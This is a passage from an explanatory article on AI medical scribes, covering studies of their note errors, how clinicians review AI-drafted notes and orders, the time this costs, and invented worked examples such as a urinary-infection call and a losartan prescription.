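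An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. In the largest sentence-by-sentence study, by researchers with ties to a vendor, doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. That figure and the 31.3% rate, which is a share of notes, may describe software of similar quality. If errors fell at random, a 50-sentence note with the lower rate would have about an even chance of containing at least one fabrication.

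Error counts also depend on who looked for errors, what instructions they had, and which kinds of error they left out. One vendor advertised that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical. Fox and colleagues didn't look for biased or stigmatising language, so their count isn't evidence that the notes were free of it. Buyers should also ask whether a fact in the wrong section counts as an omission, and when the test took place, because a later update may have changed the product.

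A hospital that tests two products on about 115 notes each can't reliably distinguish them if their true rates differ by ten points. The smaller sample had 115 notes, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 20.5% to 36.6%.

### Eleven scribes against human note-takers

Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes of the same consultations, so their census can't show whether AI scribes do worse than people. Ashok Reddy and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for the US Veterans Health Administration in *Rapid Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Technology Used for Ambient Dictation in Primary Care*.

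In a study described in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurses wrote notes from recordings of five primary-care visits performed by actors. The visits were for back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a consultation with a pharmacist and a nurse's follow-up for heart failure. According to NEJM Clinician, six raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it. They used a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) that covered ten qualities, such as accuracy and organisation, with a maximum score of 50.

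Notes written by people scored higher than AI notes on every visit and on all ten qualities. The AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. For the back-pain visit, which had background noise, EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* gives averages of 43.8 points for people and 20.3 for the scribes. The clinicians worked from the same noisy recording as the software, so the important information must have been audible. The gap was smaller when the speakers wore masks, at 42.2 against 34.8. For the heart-failure visit, epocrates reports 38.4 against 32.8.

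The effect of accents is harder to judge. Two visits included speakers with non-English accents, and TechTarget reports that the scribes performed less consistently with non-native speakers, but its article gives the wrong journal and university for the study. *Beyond human ears* cites evidence that speech recognition makes significantly more errors with African American speakers. Patients whose speech the software handles poorly may therefore get worse notes, even from a product that performs well on average.

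The study covered only five visits, so it can't separate the effect of noise from that of other features of the back-pain case. Contracts with the vendors prevented the researchers from comparing products, so the averages may include a good scribe among bad ones. Not being under the pressure of a working clinic probably helped the clinicians. The raters saw the AI notes before anyone had corrected them. Taylor Anderson, who led the audit of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there is no research on the edited note that would go into the chart.

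Staged visits may also make scribes look worse than they are in practice. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* found an average quality score of 36.2, below the scores that studies of live use had reported, but its scenarios were deliberately difficult. The quality scale is also not very reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency notes in which two ratings of the same note barely correlated, which is a reason to trust Reddy's large gaps more than the small ones.

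### Where AI notes score well, and what people get wrong

AI notes did better in other studies. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial at an outpatient service, the AI notes of 18 appointments averaged 37.06 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for the clinicians' own notes. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, the opposite of what Reddy and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that Reddy's clinicians were writing up a recording for a study, while clinicians in an outpatient service write their notes between patients.

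But the AI notes scored slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. With 18 pairs this may be chance, but it shows how a tidy note can get a higher total score despite being less accurate. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, a review, describes an older test that shows this more clearly. Notes written by ChatGPT scored 35.9 on the same quality scale, compared with 31.6 for dictated notes and 30.4 for typed ones, even though four of the eleven ChatGPT notes contained fictitious elements.

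*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that, over 710 emergency visits, Abridge's notes were similar in quality to human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports persistent omissions in notes from six scribes tested for Canadian primary care, even though the researchers rated all the notes good to excellent.

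Human-written notes also leave things out. *Beyond human ears* cites a study of home-care nurses in which about half of the problems they discussed with patients, and 21% of the interventions, were missing from the record. Not all of these gaps were mistakes, because the nurses left out some problems they considered too minor or outside their role. But an auditor who counted every missing fact as an omission would find many in human notes.

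Clinicians have also approved dangerous errors from older dictation software. In one case the software turned "normal vascular flow" into "no vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to compare fabrication in AI and physician notes directly. Raters flagged it in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes on the same visits. The authors have ties to the scribe's vendor, although the result is unfavorable to its product. The raters may also have defined fabrication broadly, since they flagged it in a fifth of the physicians' notes. The comparison still suggests that some of the failures found in any audit of AI scribes would also appear in notes that people write, and that fabrication is more common in AI notes.

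### Errors that patients noticed

Audits like these examine unsigned drafts. Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, has collected errors that patients noticed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a patient who was led to believe they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result had said "null demyelination", meaning there was none, but the scribe had dropped the word "null".

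In another case, a scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A fourth said that a doctor had told the patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Digital Trends gives much the same account, but both articles rely on a Guardian report, so they don't confirm each other.

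These cases can't show how often such errors happen. Nobody knows how many consultations they came from, and the health service in England uses 27 different scribes. Patients report only what they notice, and many never read their records. They are more likely to notice a frightening diagnosis or an unfamiliar drug than a missing symptom, so the collection probably underrepresents omissions. It may also include mistakes clinicians made while editing, because a patient who sees only the finished letter can't tell where an error came from.

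Healthwatch England's cases show that errors of this kind can reach patients. According to Fox and colleagues, the British regulator doesn't treat a scribe as a medical device if it only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, and that position depends on the review. In these cases, the clinician apparently either skipped the review or missed the error.

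## How to review and sign an AI-drafted note

Clinicians can prevent some of these errors before the software writes anything, and can look for the rest in a fixed order instead of reading the draft from top to bottom. No published trial seems to have compared a complete review routine with ordinary reading, so the case for the steps below depends on the reasons given for them. Evidence does support human review in general. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The benefit is probably smaller for ambient scribes, because a language model's mistakes look more plausible.

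### The procedure

1. Say the key findings and decisions aloud during the visit. An audio-only scribe misses whatever nobody says. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Some of them describe what the patient is pointing at ("It looks like there's a rash on your right arm"), name each part of an examination as they do it, and end the visit by going over each problem and its plan. This step rests on clinicians' experience. Guo and colleagues call for studies of whether it works, and warn that jargon spoken for the microphone may confuse the patient.

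2. Review the draft while the visit is fresh in memory, if possible before the next patient comes in. By the evening memory may be a poor check, and there may be no recording to replace it. This is mostly common sense, though it fits TMLT's advice to set time aside for checking every day.

3. Before opening the draft, list what must be in it. Half a dozen items are enough, on paper or in the head. O´Kane and colleagues report from simulations that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, and after reading a fluent draft a clinician may remember the visit the way the draft tells it. Making a list first is a reasonable response, but it is untested.

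4. Check the high-risk items first: allergies, drugs and doses, the diagnosis, the examination, anything the patient denied, and the warnings about when to seek help. This step has the most evidence behind it. Allergies and medication made up the largest group of errors in the audit by Fox and colleagues. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, recommend a similar routine that starts with drug names and doses, details of tests, patient identifiers and the certainty of diagnoses. The evidence shows where mistakes tend to be, though, and not that checking in this order catches more of them.

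5. Read the rest of the note once. This is how a reviewer finds correct facts in the wrong section and remarks that belong to somebody else's history. It is expert advice, from UTHealth Houston among others.

6. Go back to the transcript or audio where a line is doubtful. Searching for one drug name takes seconds, while rereading a whole transcript could take longer than writing the note. If the vendor has deleted both, the clinician can look at the prescription or the chart, ask the patient, or take the line out. This too is advice, but the alternative is to sign a guess.

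7. Correct the draft, then sign it. The order matters because a mistake corrected after signing may have to stay visible in the record, as in Texas. If the draft needs too much correcting, it is quicker to reject it and write the note by hand.

### What clinicians change in practice

The content analysis by Guo and colleagues compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used scribes from two vendors. The researchers divided the changes into 713 edits, each the smallest group of sentences that contained a complete change. Orders for tests and procedures appeared in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. One edit could involve several of these, so the figures add up to more than 100%. They are shares of edits, so they don't show that 40% of notes had a wrong order.

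Many of the edits were small but clinically important. One draft gave the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Another clinician changed a hospital admission to a visit to the emergency department. Others added details their specialty needs. A hand surgeon, for example, replaced a general description with measurements for individual fingers. Changes of wording were much rarer. Clinicians swapped an everyday term for a medical one, or the reverse, in 7.2% of edits, and changed how certain a statement sounded in 4.1%.

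A frequent edit does not necessarily indicate a frequent error, because the researchers had no recordings and did not check whether the draft or the clinician was right. The study included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it did not measure how many drafts entered the record unchanged. It also did not count omissions that clinicians failed to notice, such as a missing symptom.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a paper on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, reports that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the software's words in the 960 notes with data on editing, and left 14.9% of the notes exactly as drafted. Some of those drafts may have needed no changes, and others may have gone unread. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Specialty explains part of this range, since ear,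 nose and throat specialists changed about a third of the words and family doctors about a twelfth, but personal habit probably matters too.

In interviews, 26 of the 30 clinicians said they made these changes to make notes more professional or quicker to read. Twenty-five wanted the precision their specialty expects, 25 edited for billing or legal reasons, and 17 mentioned keeping the record accurate. Those who didn't mention accuracy may have taken it for granted. Still, a reviewer with only a minute can easily spend it changing "black stool" to "melena" and never check the doses.

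Most interviewees had used the scribe in more than 50 visits, so the sample largely leaves out people who tried it and gave up. Two interviewees also appear to be among the paper's authors.

### Why the assessment and plan need the most work

In the assessment and plan, the clinician explains what she thinks is wrong and what should happen next. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to this section alone, describes it as the clinician's professional analysis, which combines the patient's account with the findings. Unlike the history, which mostly records what people said in the room, this section records the clinician's thinking, and she may have said only part of that aloud. A doctor seldom tells a patient with a headache about every serious cause she has ruled out, so the software has to leave out that reasoning or guess at it.

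The draft also tends to make the clinician sound more certain than she was. One clinician whom Guo and colleagues interviewed found that the draft recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless he said the tests were meant to confirm it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared drafts with final notes and found that where clinicians replaced text, they added words such as "likely" more often than they removed them.

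Adding hedges doesn't always make a note more accurate. A specialist told Guo and colleagues that she had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", to protect herself legally in case she turned out to be wrong. A clinician reviewing a draft should make it as certain as she was when the patient left.

This section also affects payment, because billing codes draw on it. Clinicians reported that the scribe sometimes split one condition into several diagnoses, or listed as current an old illness that had only come up in conversation. Either mistake could make the visit look more complex than it was. Drafts can also leave out information an insurer wants to see. One neurosurgeon had to make sure the note stated how many weeks of physiotherapy the patient had tried, because the insurer might otherwise refuse to approve the operation.

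Heavy editing doesn't guarantee a better plan. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI interviewed simulated patients by itself and a physician then reviewed its notes. The physicians edited the plan more than any other section, in at least half of the cases, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care. These physicians hadn't taken the history, so they had less to add than a doctor who reviews a note on her own visit. She knows what she was thinking, and she can best use that knowledge by writing down her diagnosis and how sure she is before she reads the software's version. Some clinicians at Irvine go further and use the scribe only for the sections they trust. A doctor who lets it draft the history but writes the assessment herself loses some convenience, but she doesn't have to correct the section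 it handles worst.

### A telephone call, line by line

In this invented call, a 41-year-old woman phones her doctor because for two days it has burned when she urinates and she has had to go constantly. She says she had the same thing in March. She has no fever, back pain or vomiting, and she isn't pregnant. She takes sertraline, an antidepressant, and the antibiotic trimethoprim once gave her a rash. Her mother had kidney stones last month, and she wonders whether she has them too. The doctor asks her to press on her lower belly, and she says it is a bit sore.

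He tells her it is probably a bladder infection and prescribes nitrofurantoin, another antibiotic, 100 mg twice a day for five days. She should drop off a urine sample before the first dose. If she gets a fever, back pain or vomiting, she should call the same day, because the infection may have reached her kidneys.

After hanging up, the doctor makes his list before opening the draft: a rash from trimethoprim, no fever or back pain, probably a bladder infection, nitrofurantoin twice a day for five days, a urine sample first, and when to call.

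> 41-year-old woman with two days of burning on urination and frequency. Reports back pain. No fever or vomiting. Not pregnant. History of kidney stones. Takes sertraline. Examination: mild lower abdominal tenderness. Assessment: urinary tract infection. Plan: nitrofurantoin 100 mg once daily for five days. Urine culture sent. Call if symptoms persist.

It reads well, and a colleague would probably see little wrong with it. The table follows the order of his review.

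| In the draft | In the call | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of allergies | Trimethoprim gave her a rash | His list, since nothing in the text looks wrong |
| "once daily" | Twice a day | Checking the dose against his list, then against the prescription |
| "urinary tract infection" | Probably a bladder infection | Checking how certain the diagnosis was |
| "mild lower abdominal tenderness" | She pressed and said it was sore | Checking the examination, which he couldn't do by phone |
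| "Reports back pain" | She had none | Checking what she denied |
| "Call if symptoms persist" | Call the same day for fever, back pain or vomiting | Checking the warnings against his list |
| "Urine culture sent" | She still has to bring the sample | Reading the rest of the note |
| "History of kidney stones" | Her mother had them | A doubtful line, which the transcript settles |
| No mention of March | She had the same symptoms then | Nothing, because he has forgotten it too |

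The missing allergy may be the most dangerous error, because doctors often prescribe trimethoprim for this kind of infection. The back pain could also lead a colleague to change a correct treatment, because it would suggest a kidney infection, for which nitrofurantoin is a poor choice.

The last row is a limit of the procedure. The doctor's list can only contain what he remembers, and he had no reason to search the transcript for March. A recap at the end of the call might have helped, since the patient could have reminded him. The earlier infection might also be in her chart. After the review, the note reads:

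> Telephone consultation. 41-year-old woman with two days of burning on urination and frequency. No fever, back pain or vomiting. Not pregnant. Takes sertraline. Allergy: trimethoprim (rash). Not examined; patient reports soreness on pressing her lower abdomen. Probable bladder infection. Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for five days. Patient to bring urine sample before first dose, and to call the same day if she develops fever, back pain or vomiting.

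He left "burning on urination" alone, although some colleagues would have changed it to "dysuria".

### What careful review costs in time

HealthDay (2026) reported that a year after AI scribes were installed, the doctors who used them most saved more than half an hour of work a day. It attributed this to a five-hospital study in the Journal of the American Medical Association. The main text of that study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), doesn't give a half-hour figure.

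The study compared 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic centres. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, access was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits spent 27.3 fewer minutes on documentation and 21.3 fewer in the system. Savings in documentation time grew with use, so the heaviest users may well have saved more than half an hour. The estimates are most robust for the first five months and are weaker evidence of what happens after a year.

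Suppose a doctor signs 20 AI-drafted notes a day and decides to spend one more minute on each.

| Time saved per day | Minutes saved | Left after 20 more minutes of review | Extra review per note that uses up the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press figure, heaviest users | 30 | 10 | 90 seconds |
| Frequent users, documentation | 27.3 | 7.3 | 82 seconds |
| Frequent users, all time in the record system | 21.3 | 1.3 | 64 seconds |
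| All clinicians with access, documentation | 16.0 | −4.0 | 48 seconds |
| All clinicians with access, all time in the record system | 13.4 | −6.6 | 40 seconds |

The measured savings should already account for any editing clinicians did in the record system, so the extra minute is additional. For the average clinician in the study, that minute would more than cancel the savings.

The calculation is rough. It assumes 20 visits a day, but Rotenstein and colleagues put the average at about 20 a week, and savings may be larger in a busy practice. "Frequent users" also includes people who used the scribe for only half of their visits. On a 20-visit day they would have ten AI drafts to check, which would take ten minutes and leave them with about 17 minutes saved. On the other hand, clinicians at four of the five centres chose whether to adopt the scribe. Those who volunteered may have been keener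 than their colleagues or better at using it, although the statistical method corrects for some such differences.

Other studies also found time savings that leave little time for extra review. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a saving of 73 seconds per patient, which one more minute of review would reduce to 13 seconds. A randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, described in HealthDay's *AI-Based Ambient Scribes May Reduce Physician Documentation Time, Burnout* (2025), assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. According to Rotenstein and colleagues, one scribe reduced documentation time by 9.5% and the other did not. With the second scribe, any extra review would make documentation take longer than it does without a scribe.

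So saving time is a weak reason to buy an AI scribe if clinicians check its notes properly. A better reason is that the work becomes more pleasant, because correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note and the doctor can look at the patient instead of the keyboard. Rotenstein told TechTarget that the benefit may be in clinicians' experience at work rather than in going home earlier. Her study found no significant change in time spent in the record system outside working hours.

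A buyer should assume that careful review will use most of the saved time, and ask whether the tool is still worth its price. Clinicians can review carefully only if the hospital leaves that time free. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the health system Kaiser Permanente, told HealthDay he worries that managers will schedule more patients because they expect the tool to save time, which would also give him more notes to correct. None of the hospitals in Rotenstein's study required clinicians to book extra patients in return for an AI scribe, and it would be sensible for any buyer to adopt the same policy.

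Some notes need more review time than others. A note for a repeat visit for a stable condition may need 20 extra seconds, and one for a new patient with six problems may need several minutes.

### Hard cases

Mental health notes depend heavily on cues that a microphone picks up poorly or misses. Boyer said that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say, and that the software struggles with such cues. A psychiatric clinician at Irvine called the drafts of the assessment and plan "severely lacking". Saying findings aloud is less useful here, because a therapist can hardly say in front of a patient that he seems guarded.

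The clinician should write the risk assessment and the observations of mood, speech and behaviour herself. She should check that the note records the question about suicidal thoughts even if the answer was no. Irvine clinicians reported that the scribe sometimes left out negative answers to screening questions, and a later reader can't tell an omitted "no" from a question nobody asked. If little of the draft remains after these changes, it is reasonable not to use a scribe for such visits. Kaiser says it doesn't require its clinicians to use AI.

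Delayed signing is sometimes unavoidable, for example when an emergency interrupts the clinic. The clinician can still take fifteen seconds after the visit to write down the list from step three, which will be far more reliable that evening than a list reconstructed from memory. If days have passed and there is no list, she should treat the draft as if a stranger had written it and check it against the transcript, the prescriptions and the test orders. Anything important that she can't confirm this way is worth a call to the patient and shouldn't stay in the note just because it sounds right.

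Trainees seem to save the most time. In Rotenstein's study, the 37 resident doctors with access to a scribe spent 94 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, though the small sample makes this figure uncertain. Trainees are also the least experienced at recognising a wrong dose or an implausible diagnosis, and writing the assessment is part of how they learn to reason. A trainee should therefore write her own assessment before reading the draft.

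The supervising doctor may have been in the room for only five minutes of a thirty-minute visit. He can confirm what he saw and did himself, and should ask the trainee about the rest. His statement should make clear which part was his. In that case, a standard statement that he personally performed the whole service would be false.

When several people speak during a visit, the software may attribute words to the wrong person. At Irvine, one draft recorded a transplant as the patient's when it was her spouse who had had it. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss chemotherapy orders for a different patient, and the conversation ended up in the note. Pausing the recording during interruptions and addressing people by name or role both help. If two clinicians share a visit, each should check the part that records their own findings, since neither can remember what the other saw. They also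 need to agree who signs what, or each may assume that the other has checked the note.

Adding a dated correction to a signed note isn't enough, because people may already have acted on the mistake and a correction at the bottom of the note won't reach them. If the doctor in the example had signed the note without the trimethoprim allergy, he would need to correct the note and add the allergy to the allergy list, where pharmacists and other doctors look. If the error could already have affected treatment, he should phone the patient and whoever is treating her. He should also check her later notes for the same error, because colleagues often copy text from one visit to the next.

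## How to check an AI-drafted order

The doctor has to find the mistakes in an order before signing it, because people act on a signed order the same day. Many of these mistakes arise during the several steps the software takes to turn speech into an order.

### From talk to a pended order

At least five companies offer software that drafts or suggests orders from a recorded visit. Epic says its built-in scribe, AI Charting, queues up orders based on the conversation. Abridge's *Product Pulse* lists drugs, lab tests, imaging, referrals, procedures and immunizations among the orders it drafts. Oracle (2026) announced order drafting for American customers in February, and Suki (2025) started with prescriptions in a single record system, athenahealth. Microsoft promises less, and its Dragon Copilot documentation, *Manage orders*, calls the suggestions "memory aids", which the clinician can copy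 into the record system's order search. All of these descriptions come from the vendors.

The software first has to recognise that the doctor has decided to order something. Suki says this is difficult because clinicians talk about orders informally and in shorthand, and Microsoft tells clinicians to say clearly that they intend to place an order. The software will turn passing mentions into orders if its threshold is too low, and miss decisions that the doctor phrased vaguely if it is too high.

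It then matches the decision to an entry in the ordering catalogue, the record system's list of everything a clinician can order. In Microsoft's integrated version, the record system finds one or more matching entries and shows the clinician a selection list. One spoken name may fit several entries. "Metoprolol" could mean a form that patients usually take twice a day or a slow-release form that they take once a day. A misheard name can also lead to the wrong drug or to none. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) reports that at OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital that uses Epic's scribe, the stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. That mistake would probably produce no order, because no catalogue has an entry for plant care.

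The details are the next thing to check. Suki's software fills in the directions, quantity, refills, frequency and duration, and links the order to a diagnosis. Doctors often leave much of this unsaid. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated medication histories. The scribe recorded the strength and form of drugs correctly 97% of the time with video, but only 28% of the time from sound alone. The software therefore has to get the missing details elsewhere. Oracle's software uses the patient's past orders, the physician's favourite orders and the organisation's preferences. At OLVG, the software uses the chart to turn a spoken "diuretic" into furosemide 20 mg once daily. This helps if the doctor wants the usual dose and the chart is up to date. Otherwise, the software produces a complete, normal-looking order that the doctor didn't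 intend.

The software leaves an AI-drafted order pended until the clinician signs it. An unsigned order has no effect, so a clinician who mistakes suggested orders for placed ones may leave the patient without a drug or a test.

### How accurate the drafts are

There seem to be no independent published studies of how often these products draft wrong orders. The closest evidence comes from researchers at two technology companies, who tested general language models rather than the products hospitals buy.

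*Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that Microsoft staff ran. Six teams had to extract 255 orders from 100 staged or scripted consultations. The best team scored 81.8 out of 100 for matching its orders to the correct ones. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of drafted orders that correspond to a real one and the share of real orders that appear in the draft. If the two shares were equal, the team's software would have missed about 46 of the 255 orders and invented about as many.

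The organisers matched orders by shared words, so an order with the wrong dose could still count as a match. The same team scored 66.8 on the wording of the orders and 29.5 on the reason for each order. Timing received even less attention. In the organisers' example, a doctor wants a diabetes blood test in about a month, but the model answer gives only the name of the test.

Medically trained annotators decided which orders were correct, and some of their choices were debatable. In the same example, the doctor says "let's continue with omeprazole", but the annotators left omeprazole off the list of correct orders because he didn't explicitly renew it. A doctor whose patient was about to run out might have meant those words as a renewal.

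In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), Cohen, Shah and colleagues at Amazon ran the same test with a newer model, which scored about 70. They then altered the conversations in ways that occur in real clinics. The score fell to between 51 and 54 when they removed relevant remarks, replaced details with phrases like "same as last time", or put the doctor's words into lay language, such as "run some bloodwork" for a lipid panel. When the software could ask up to five short questions, the score recovered to between 65 and 69. But a simulated clinician with the correct list of orders answered the questions, so a busy doctor's answers would probably help less.

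The scoring method makes the errors look somewhat worse than they are. Even when Cohen and colleagues gave the model the correct orders, it scored only 76.4 on the unaltered conversations. The drop of 16 to 19 points is more informative because the scoring method stayed the same. It suggests that doctors will get better drafts if they say the full name of the drug or test aloud, along with the dose.

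### When talk becomes action

Fox and colleagues audited notes, not orders, but an AI scribe that records something as done when it was only discussed could make the same error in an order.

Fox and colleagues counted 14 instances, across four consultations, of scribes recording options as issued prescriptions. For example, a choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions. If both were pended as orders, the patient could end up taking both drugs.

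Planned tests recorded as done were more common, with 32 findings from 11 consultations. The patient may then not get the test. If the note records that the clinic performed an ECG today, a colleague has no reason to order one, and software that drafts orders from the note has no basis for drafting one.

Eleven findings concerned a thumb splint that a clinician proposed and immediately took back. They all came from one consultation, so this audit can't show how often scribes mishandle retractions. However, *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, lists keeping an earlier statement despite a later correction as one of their predictable errors. Doctors often think aloud and change their minds, so they should look for this error in particular.

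The true numbers are probably higher, because the reviewing models rejected debatable cases, and how firmly a doctor meant something is often debatable. The models upheld only 4.5% of suspected cases where a plan was written as done or a possibility as definite, compared with 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and measurements.

The Amsterdam cardiologists found another kind of unintended instruction. After a patient described their cancer history, the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". A cardiologist doesn't manage chemotherapy, and the patient's oncologist may have had reasons to stop it. Meijer and de Jong write that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and that this habit proved unsafe with AI drafts. A junior doctor wouldn't normally advise on another department's treatment, so an experienced reader doesn't expect such a line.

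### The check, in order

The clinician should ask six questions about every pended order. Their sequence is based on common sense, since no trial appears to have tested it.

1. Did I decide this? Delete anything that was only an option, a retracted idea, another doctor's treatment or a remark about the past. This question comes first because there is no point in checking the dose of a drug nobody meant to prescribe.
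2. Is it for this patient? Check the name and date of birth on the order, especially if relatives spoke during the visit or another chart was open.
3. Is this the drug and dose I chose? Compare the name, form, strength, route and frequency with the decision itself. It isn't enough that the dose looks normal.
4. Is it safe with this patient's allergies, kidney function and current drugs? Look these up in the chart, because the conversation may not have covered them.
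5. Is the timing right? This includes the start date, the duration, the number of refills and the date of any test.
6. Is anything I decided missing? Compare the whole list with the decisions made during the visit, including decisions to stop a drug.

For the last question, the clinician can use the short list made before reading the draft note.

### One prescription, checked

The woman with the cough can serve as an example again. Suppose her doctor says: "We could try amlodipine, but it might make your ankles swell, so let's go with losartan, 25 milligrams once a day. Stop the lisinopril today and have a blood test in two weeks." He has chosen a low dose because she has kidney disease. The software pends three orders:

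> Losartan 50 mg, one tablet by mouth once daily. 90 tablets, 3 refills. For high blood pressure.
>
> Amlodipine 5 mg, one tablet by mouth once daily. 90 tablets, 3 refills. For high blood pressure.
>
> Blood test: potassium and kidney function. Today.

He decided on losartan but not amlodipine, so he deletes the amlodipine order. The losartan order is for the right patient, but the dose is wrong. The software filled in his usual starting dose of 50 mg instead of the dose he said.

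He opens her chart to answer the fourth question. Her last potassium result was normal, which matters because losartan can raise potassium. He remembers that she said no when he asked whether her lips had ever swollen on lisinopril. If he weren't sure of her answer, he would have to ask again before signing.

Ninety tablets with three refills would last about a year, but he wants to see the blood test before committing her to the drug. He changes the prescription to 30 tablets with no refills. He also moves the test to a later date, because blood taken today can't show how she responds to a drug she hasn't started.

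Then he looks for what is missing and finds no order to stop the lisinopril. He takes it off her medication list and cancels the remaining refills at the pharmacy, which might otherwise keep supplying it. He signs a prescription for losartan 25 mg once daily, 30 tablets, no refills.

### Signing one by one or in bulk

Many record systems let a clinician sign several orders with one click. No study seems to have compared error rates between bulk signing and signing one by one, but bulk signing has an obvious weakness, because a clinician who sees that four orders out of five are right is more likely to trust the fifth. In the example, one click would have sent the wrong dose, the unwanted drug and the badly timed test.

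Signing orders one by one, rather than all at once, brings each order to the clinician's attention, though a doctor can still click through them without thinking. It also makes it easier to miss problems that only show up in the full list, such as a missing order or two antibiotics for the same infection that each look fine alone.

A sensible compromise is to ask the first five questions about each order separately, then check the whole list for duplicates and omissions. After that, it matters little whether the doctor signs with one click or five. Bulk signing is dangerous when the screen shows the names of the orders but hides the doses, or when the list mixes several patients. Insulin, blood thinners, opioids and other drugs for which a small mistake can do serious harm are worth signing individually anyway, which takes less than a minute for five orders at ten seconds each.

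### What the later checks catch

Record systems check orders automatically. Commure's *Enter Orders*, the documentation for one such system, describes alerts that appear after the clinician clicks to sign. They flag interactions between two drugs, drugs that conflict with a patient's allergy or disease, and duplicate orders. The alerts depend on the chart, so they can't warn of an allergy that nobody entered. Doctors also see so many irrelevant alerts that they often click past them.

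A pharmacist can question an unusual dose, or notice a conflict with a drug another doctor prescribed. In a hospital, the nurse who gives the drug may notice that the patient's blood pressure is already low. These checks test whether an order is safe and plausible, but they can't test whether the doctor intended it, because the pharmacist and the nurse usually weren't in the room.

Here is what would probably have happened to the mistakes in the example if the doctor had signed everything:

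| Mistake | Automatic alert | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Losartan 50 mg instead of 25 mg | None, because 50 mg is the usual starting dose | Unlikely to object |
| Amlodipine as well as losartan | None, because doctors often combine them | Unlikely to object |
| Lisinopril not stopped | Likely, if it is on her medication list | Likely to call |
| Blood test today | None | Doesn't see it |

The alert and the pharmacist would probably catch the lisinopril, because the combination is known to be dangerous. The other orders are ordinary treatment for high blood pressure, but a double dose of one drug together with an unwanted second one could lower her blood pressure enough to make her faint.

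The patient is often the only other person who heard the decision. If the doctor tells her at the end of the visit to expect one new drug, 25 mg once a day, she can question a second bottle at the pharmacy.

### How verbal orders compare

Medicine has long had rules for spoken orders. A surgeon whose hands are sterile may tell a nurse what to give, and the nurse enters the order. Under federal rules, staff at American hospitals should use verbal orders for drugs infrequently, and only people authorised by hospital policy may accept them. The prescriber, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, must promptly date, time and authenticate the order. Accreditors also expect the person who takes the order to write it down and read it back so that the prescriber can confirm it. Commure's *Entering Orders* says that a nurse using Commure's system must enter the ordering provider and the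 source of the order.

A pended AI order is safer than a verbal order in one way, because the clinician signs it before anyone acts on it. With a verbal order, the clinician may sign hours after the patient received the drug. But a nurse who takes a verbal order knows it is an order, and she can ask "25 or 50?" or object if it makes no sense. An ambient scribe records the clinician's conversation with someone else and has to infer which parts were orders.

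AI-drafted orders could also become the normal way to prescribe, whereas verbal orders are meant to be exceptions. Abridge (2025), citing the National Center for Health Statistics, says that nearly three-quarters of outpatient visits lead to at least one prescription order.

The read-back is the most useful part of the older rules. A doctor who ends the visit with a spoken recap can do something similar by comparing the list of pended orders with what he said. This only works if he reads the list, because the software won't wait for his confirmation as a nurse would.

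### Renewals without a doctor's prior approval

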